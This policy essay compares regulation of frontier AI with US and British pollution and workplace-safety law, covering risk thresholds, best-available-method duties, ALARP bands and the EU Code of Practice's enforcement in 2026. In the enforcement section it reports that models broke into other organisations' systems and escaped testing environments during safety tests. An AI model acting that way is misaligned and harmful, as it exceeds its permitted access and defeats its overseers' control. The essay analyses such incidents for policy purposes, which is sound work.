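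The later development of the filters partly resembles that of scrubbers. A company with a fixed safety requirement has a strong reason to make compliance cheaper, as Anthropic did with its second generation of classifiers. But that generation was also harder to bypass than the first. Power stations had no comparable reason to keep improving their scrubbers, because sulphur dioxide, unlike an attacker, doesn't adapt to them.

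### Ambitious but achievable

The car case mostly supports Karnofsky's view that a target should be ambitious but achievable. Engineers already had promising catalysts for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in 1970, and carmakers were using them within five years. They had no comparable solution for nitrogen oxides, and that limit took the longest to meet. California's electric car target also failed at first because nobody had a suitable battery.

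However, the car case shows how hard it is to know what is achievable. If Congress had asked the American carmakers what limit they could meet, it would have set a much weaker one, and Honda would have proved them wrong within two years. An AI regulator that relied on developers' forecasts would have the same problem, and would do better to look for a safeguard that already works on a small scale.

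The car limits also applied to every company that sold cars in the United States. Karnofsky was writing about a company that might have had to stop alone while its competitors continued. A target can be impossible for a company acting alone and still be achievable for an industry with a common deadline. A common deadline would give companies more time to work on protection against the best state hackers, though it would not make that protection technically possible.

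Congress could also tolerate being wrong about the date. When carmakers missed the original deadline for nitrogen oxides, Americans breathed dirtier air for longer, but the government kept pressing and eventually got the limit it wanted. If AI developers miss a deadline for a safeguard against a catastrophe, a government that extends the deadline accepts the risk of the catastrophe in the meantime. If the government refuses to extend it, companies have to withhold their models, possibly for years.

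## Rules that combine a ceiling with a duty to use the best methods

The American clean-air programme pairs a cap on added pollution with a duty to use the best technology. American law on toxic air pollution, workplace safety law in the United States and Britain, and the EU's Code of Practice for AI also combine some judgment about tolerable risk with some duty to use good methods.

In the earlier model of a developer, the threshold was 0.0001 a year (1 in 10,000) and the best safeguards removed 99 percent of the risk. If the developer had to satisfy both rules, the stricter one would decide the outcome, which would be the best-available rule for an AI model whose risk without safeguards was below 0.01 a year and the threshold for a more dangerous one.

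A regulator that knew all these figures could apply the two rules in either order. In practice it usually has to finish one step before starting the next, and it can get stuck.

### Technology first, then risk

Congress rewrote the law on toxic air pollution in 1990 and kept a smaller role for the risk-based approach, which had stalled. The EPA first makes plants match the best performers in their industry. Within eight years it must estimate the remaining risk and decide whether the public has an "ample margin of safety". A federal court explained in *Citizens for Pennsylvania's Future v. Wheeler* that Congress meant this residual-risk review for dangers that "might linger" after the technology standards.

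By then the EPA had found a way to use the old test. Its 1989 rule on benzene emissions used two risk limits, one in 10,000 and one in a million, instead of choosing between them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the EPA still generally follows this approach for carcinogens. The agency estimates the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk and uses the result to decide what to do next.

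| Cancer risk of the most exposed person | What the EPA does |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million or less | Requires nothing more |
| Between 1 and 100 in a million | Considers cost and feasibility, and may require more |
| 100 in a million or more | Generally finds the risk unacceptable and requires reductions |

The agency also considers other illnesses, the number of people exposed and the uncertainty of its estimates, so 100 in a million is not a completely firm limit.

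It is hard to find out how often these reviews have led to tighter limits, because EPA's *Risk and Technology Review of the National Emissions Standards* lists the reviews and their dates but not their results. Many of the reviews left the limits unchanged. In December 2008 the EPA (2008) finished reviewing eight categories of plant that make rubber, plastics and chemicals, and concluded that none needed further controls. In 2021 it also kept its existing limits for makers of refractory products, such as furnace bricks.

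Even when a review leads to a stricter rule, the estimated risk may not be the reason. The EPA combines the residual-risk review with its first review of technology, and according to the Environmental Law Reporter, it banned mercury emissions from one type of chlorine plant because of the technology review. The risk review has mattered more in other cases. In 2012 the EPA found the risk from lead smelters that recycle batteries unacceptable and tightened their limits, and in 2024 it did the same for plants that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas.

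The EPA also has wide discretion in the middle band. In *Nat Resrc Def Cncl, et al v. EPA* (Silberman, 2008), the court reviewed the agency's decision not to change its standard for synthetic organic chemical plants. Environmental groups argued that the law required the agency to bring the risk down to one in a million. The court held instead that a risk above one in a million obliges the EPA to consider a stricter standard, but that the agency can decide the existing one is good enough.

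The law requires the risk review only once, which is a weakness if scientists later discover that a pollutant is more dangerous than they thought. The EPA classified ethylene oxide as a carcinogen in 2016. Five years later, its inspector general found that the agency had not carried out new reviews for most of the industries that emit ethylene oxide or chloroprene, which it had classified as a likely carcinogen. In 2024 the EPA reviewed the synthetic organic chemical plants again and tightened their limits on both chemicals.

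### Risk first, then feasibility

American workplace law reverses the order because of two Supreme Court decisions. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency assumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe, so it chose the lowest level that companies could feasibly reach.

The Court struck this limit down in the *Benzene* case (1980). Justice Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk at the existing level, because otherwise it could impose enormous costs for very little benefit. He gave two examples instead of setting a number. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from drinking chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing petrol vapour might well be.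 OSHA has since treated one in a thousand over a working life as a rough guide.

In the *Cotton Dust* case (1981), the Supreme Court rejected textile companies' argument that OSHA also had to show that a limit's benefits justified its costs. Congress had told OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible", which the Court read as "capable of being done". Once OSHA has found a significant risk, it must reduce the risk as far as the industry can manage, technically and economically.

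The risk threshold in this system therefore triggers a duty but does not cap the risk that remains. OSHA expected about 13 percent of workers to develop at least early signs of byssinosis, a lung disease caused by cotton dust, under its limit for yarn mills, compared with 25 percent under the limit the industry wanted.

OSHA eventually carried out the risk assessment that the Court had demanded for benzene. It estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working life would cause 95 additional leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that exposure to 1 part per million would cause 10. In 1987 it reissued the limit of 1 part per million that the Court had struck down. Workers had spent seven more years under the old limit of 10 parts per million, although companies could have met the lower one. Even at the new limit, the estimated risk was ten times the level OSHA uses as a guide to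 significant risk.

If an AI law made a regulator show that a danger was significant before requiring safeguards, the regulator could not require expensive safeguards for trivial dangers. But it also could not require any safeguards against biological weapons while the evidence was inconclusive, which could be for years. A law that started with the best methods, as Congress did for air toxics, would require good filters in the meantime.

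### The British bands

British regulators apply both a ceiling and a duty. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out three regions of risk in its 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

| Region | Yearly risk of death | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
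| Tolerable | Between these limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Maintain its precautions, usually without a detailed case for doing more |

The HSE suggested treating the risk from a single site as intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years.

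These figures are guidelines. The legal duty, set by a 1974 act, is to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of that phrase comes largely from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a coal miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer can omit a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under the 1974 act, an employer accused of doing too little must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

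A regulator can express gross disproportion in money. Suppose 100 people live beside a chemical plant and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there, which is half the limit. A new valve would halve that risk over its 20-year working life, preventing an expected 0.05 deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the valve's benefit is £100,000.

Suppose the valve costs £400,000. A plant under a fixed threshold would not have to buy it, and the valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the plant would probably have to buy it. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, officials suggested that a company should spend up to ten times the benefit when the risk to the public is high and up to twice when it is low. With a factor of ten, the plant would have to spend up to £1 million on the valve.

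If each neighbour's risk were only 1 in 500,000, the same valve would prevent 0.002 deaths, worth £4,000. With a factor of two, the plant would have to spend at most £8,000 on it. ALARP therefore gives companies a reason to keep reducing risk below the limit and a point at which they can stop. The NRC found no such stopping point in the way American nuclear operators applied ALARA.

Companies rarely do this calculation for ordinary hazards. The HSE expects them to start with established good practice and generally does not let them use a cost estimate to justify doing less. So ALARP usually includes a modest best-available rule, and the calculation matters mainly for deciding whether a company must do more than good practice requires.

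For AI, the calculation would give a clear answer only when a safeguard's cost is very low or very high. Suppose a model adds between 0.01 and 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that would do $10 billion of damage, and a new safeguard would halve that added chance. The safeguard is then worth between $500,000 and $50 million a year. If the developer must spend up to ten times what a safeguard is worth, it clearly has to buy this one at less than $5 million a year and clearly doesn't at more than $500 million. Anything in between is open to argument. But many useful safeguards might cost less than $5 million a year, and a regulator could require those without resolving the uncertainty about the risk.

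### What the EU Code requires

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is the most developed combined rule for frontier AI. It leaves the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. The developer must define tiers of risk for each of four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, so they are mostly capability thresholds. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached.

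The developer must also estimate the likelihood and severity of each danger, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate", so the developer can comply without stating the residual risk as a number.

When a developer compares a model's risk with its own criteria, it has to leave a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, for abilities the tests missed, and for attackers who get around the safeguards. The Code does not specify the margin's size. If the risk is not acceptable, or soon won't be, the developer has to reduce it before continuing to develop, release or use the model. The developer may have to restrict or recall the model.

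The Code's duty to use the best methods is stricter for measuring risk than for reducing it. Model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates must be "at least state-of-the-art", while safeguards need only be "appropriate" and robust enough to withstand attackers. Under the glossary's definition, an appropriate measure can be state of the art, better than that, or merely "best practice", meaning what developers accept as best. An introductory recital says that appropriate measures will "often" mean at least the state of the art.

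This leaves room for a developer to stop at its own limit, arguing that its filter keeps the risk acceptable and a better one is unnecessary. The AI Office could answer with the recital, which allows a less advanced method only if that method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This exception is sensible for weak models. If a model fails simple biology questions, a quick test is enough, without a laboratory trial. But a developer whose models pass most of its quick tests, as Anthropic's do, could not use the exception.

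The Code is more specific about protecting model weights. Developers must at least plan for non-government attackers comparable to a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Developers can replace most of the listed security measures with others that achieve the same purpose, much as a factory can choose its own filter. The Code exempts models less capable than one people can already download. This is reasonable because a thief would gain little, but each new downloadable model also exempts some older ones.

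### Its legal status and the first months of enforcement

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and signing is one way to show that they do. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign has to prove compliance in some other way. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a developer had broken the law even if it had followed every step.

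The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. By early September the Commission had written to more than 30 companies, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

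The AI Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had already warned in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

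Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers incidents in which a model escapes from a testing environment, the problem identified in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Code covers development as well as release, but it requires the full risk assessment only before a developer puts a model on the market. Until then, lighter tests at certain points in training can be enough. A model may therefore escape during its own safety testing before anyone has decided whether its risk is acceptable. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that Google reported a similar incident, so the problem is not limited to one careless company.

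As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not fined a developer or ordered it to withdraw a model by early December. Its procedural rules for fines were still a draft in October (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The AI Office has so far shown that it will demand information when it doesn't trust what companies volunteer, but not yet whether it would reject a developer's definition of acceptable risk, which is the most important test of the Code's ceiling.

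### Few direct proposals

Very few people have argued directly that frontier AI should be subject to ALARP or to a best-available rule like those in pollution law. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) comes close, but it is about "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission had proposed that developers of these systems reduce risk "as far as possible". The article objects that, in practice, the level of risk society bears would depend on a vague "state of the art" with no principle behind it. It recommends ALARP because people already understand it and it compares costs and benefits explicitly. Legislators instead chose "as far as technically feasible", which is closer to the *Cotton Dust* rule.

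*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the British test to complex models in safety-critical engineering. It covers whether the benefits of using such a model justify the additional risk of error, a much narrower question than whether to release a general-purpose AI. Feakins and colleagues include ALARP and gross disproportion in their method for frontier models, but they mainly discuss how to write safety cases. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. An ALARP argument written by a developer's own staff could easily become such an exercise.

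American bills have mostly dealt with who should supervise developers. In September 2026, Senators Schatz and Warner introduced a bill that, according to Mills, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Such a board could enforce a threshold, a best-available rule or both. The "duty of care" that senators were discussing the same month resembles the British duty to do what is reasonable but lacks the British ceiling.

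The closest American attempt at a combined rule was California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to take reasonable care and consider the industry's best practices. Neither the prohibition nor the duty of care was defined numerically, so courts would have had to decide how strict they were.

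### If nobody can measure the ceiling

A combined rule still depends on a risk estimate, which may be badly wrong. In the model at the start of this section, suppose a regulator believes the risk without safeguards is 0.005 a year when it is really 0.05. Under the threshold alone, the developer would install safeguards that remove 98 percent of the risk, and the true residual risk would be 0.001, ten times the limit. If the developer also had to use the best safeguards, which remove 99 percent, the residual risk would be half that, 0.0005. This is still five times the limit, and the regulator would not know the limit had been exceeded.

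This protection works only if the duty applies regardless of the estimate. Under the *Benzene* order, an agency that underestimates the risk may never require anything. Under ALARP, a low estimate could put a dangerous model in the broadly acceptable region, where the developer has to do little. A regulator that uses bands for AI should therefore put a model in the lowest one only when there is good evidence that the model is harmless. The EU Code's "conclusively" is a suitable standard.

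A regulator could also use a rough ceiling. It may be unable to tell whether a risk is 0.0001 or 0.0005, but still recognise a model that would let thousands of people make a weapon when the best filter fails for one attacker in 20. The ceiling would then stop only the worst releases, and most of the risk reduction for other releases would come from the duty to use the best methods.

### If the duty becomes an excuse

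A company that has installed the best safeguards in use can make a sympathetic case for going ahead even if the remaining risk is over the limit, because it has done everything its competitors have done and stopping it would cost billions. This argument succeeds in workplace law, where OSHA can't require more than is feasible, no matter how many workers will still fall ill. Accepting the remaining risk may be tolerable for a known disease in one industry, but it is much harder to defend for a catastrophe that could kill people who never agreed to the risk.

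British guidance avoids this by leaving cost out of the decision in the unacceptable region. The EU Code also makes acceptable risk a separate condition for going ahead, but the developer chooses the criteria. A developer could decide that a risk is acceptable whenever its safeguards match the best in the industry, and the ceiling would then add nothing to the duty. The Code requires the developer to justify its criteria, so the AI Office could reject a circular one. A ceiling set by the government would be safer.

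### Paying twice

Running both systems is expensive, and the EPA has struggled to keep up with its residual-risk reviews. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy* (2022) found that 93 of 169 categories of plant had an overdue review of risk, technology or both. The EPA had not begun 65 of these reviews. It had completed combined reviews for 55 categories since 2015, all but one under a court order or legal settlement.

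A combined review takes between 34 and 74 months, partly because the EPA has to collect emissions data and model the risk. The EPA would have to finish about 21 technology reviews a year to cover all 169 categories every eight years. It was completing about eight combined reviews a year, plus some that covered technology alone, with a little over 50 staff. Its budget for this work fell from $6.7 million to $3.6 million between 2020 and 2021.

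An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise, but much less time. A 34-month review would probably end after the developer had replaced the model several times. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Some of the same work serves both rules. A developer that has tested how attackers get past its filter can use the results both to compare filters and to estimate the remaining risk. The regulator can also set the best-available standard once for the whole industry rather than for every release, and require detailed risk assessments only for models that don't pass quick tests. But as models improve, fewer of the newest ones will pass those tests, so the expensive assessments will increasingly become the norm.
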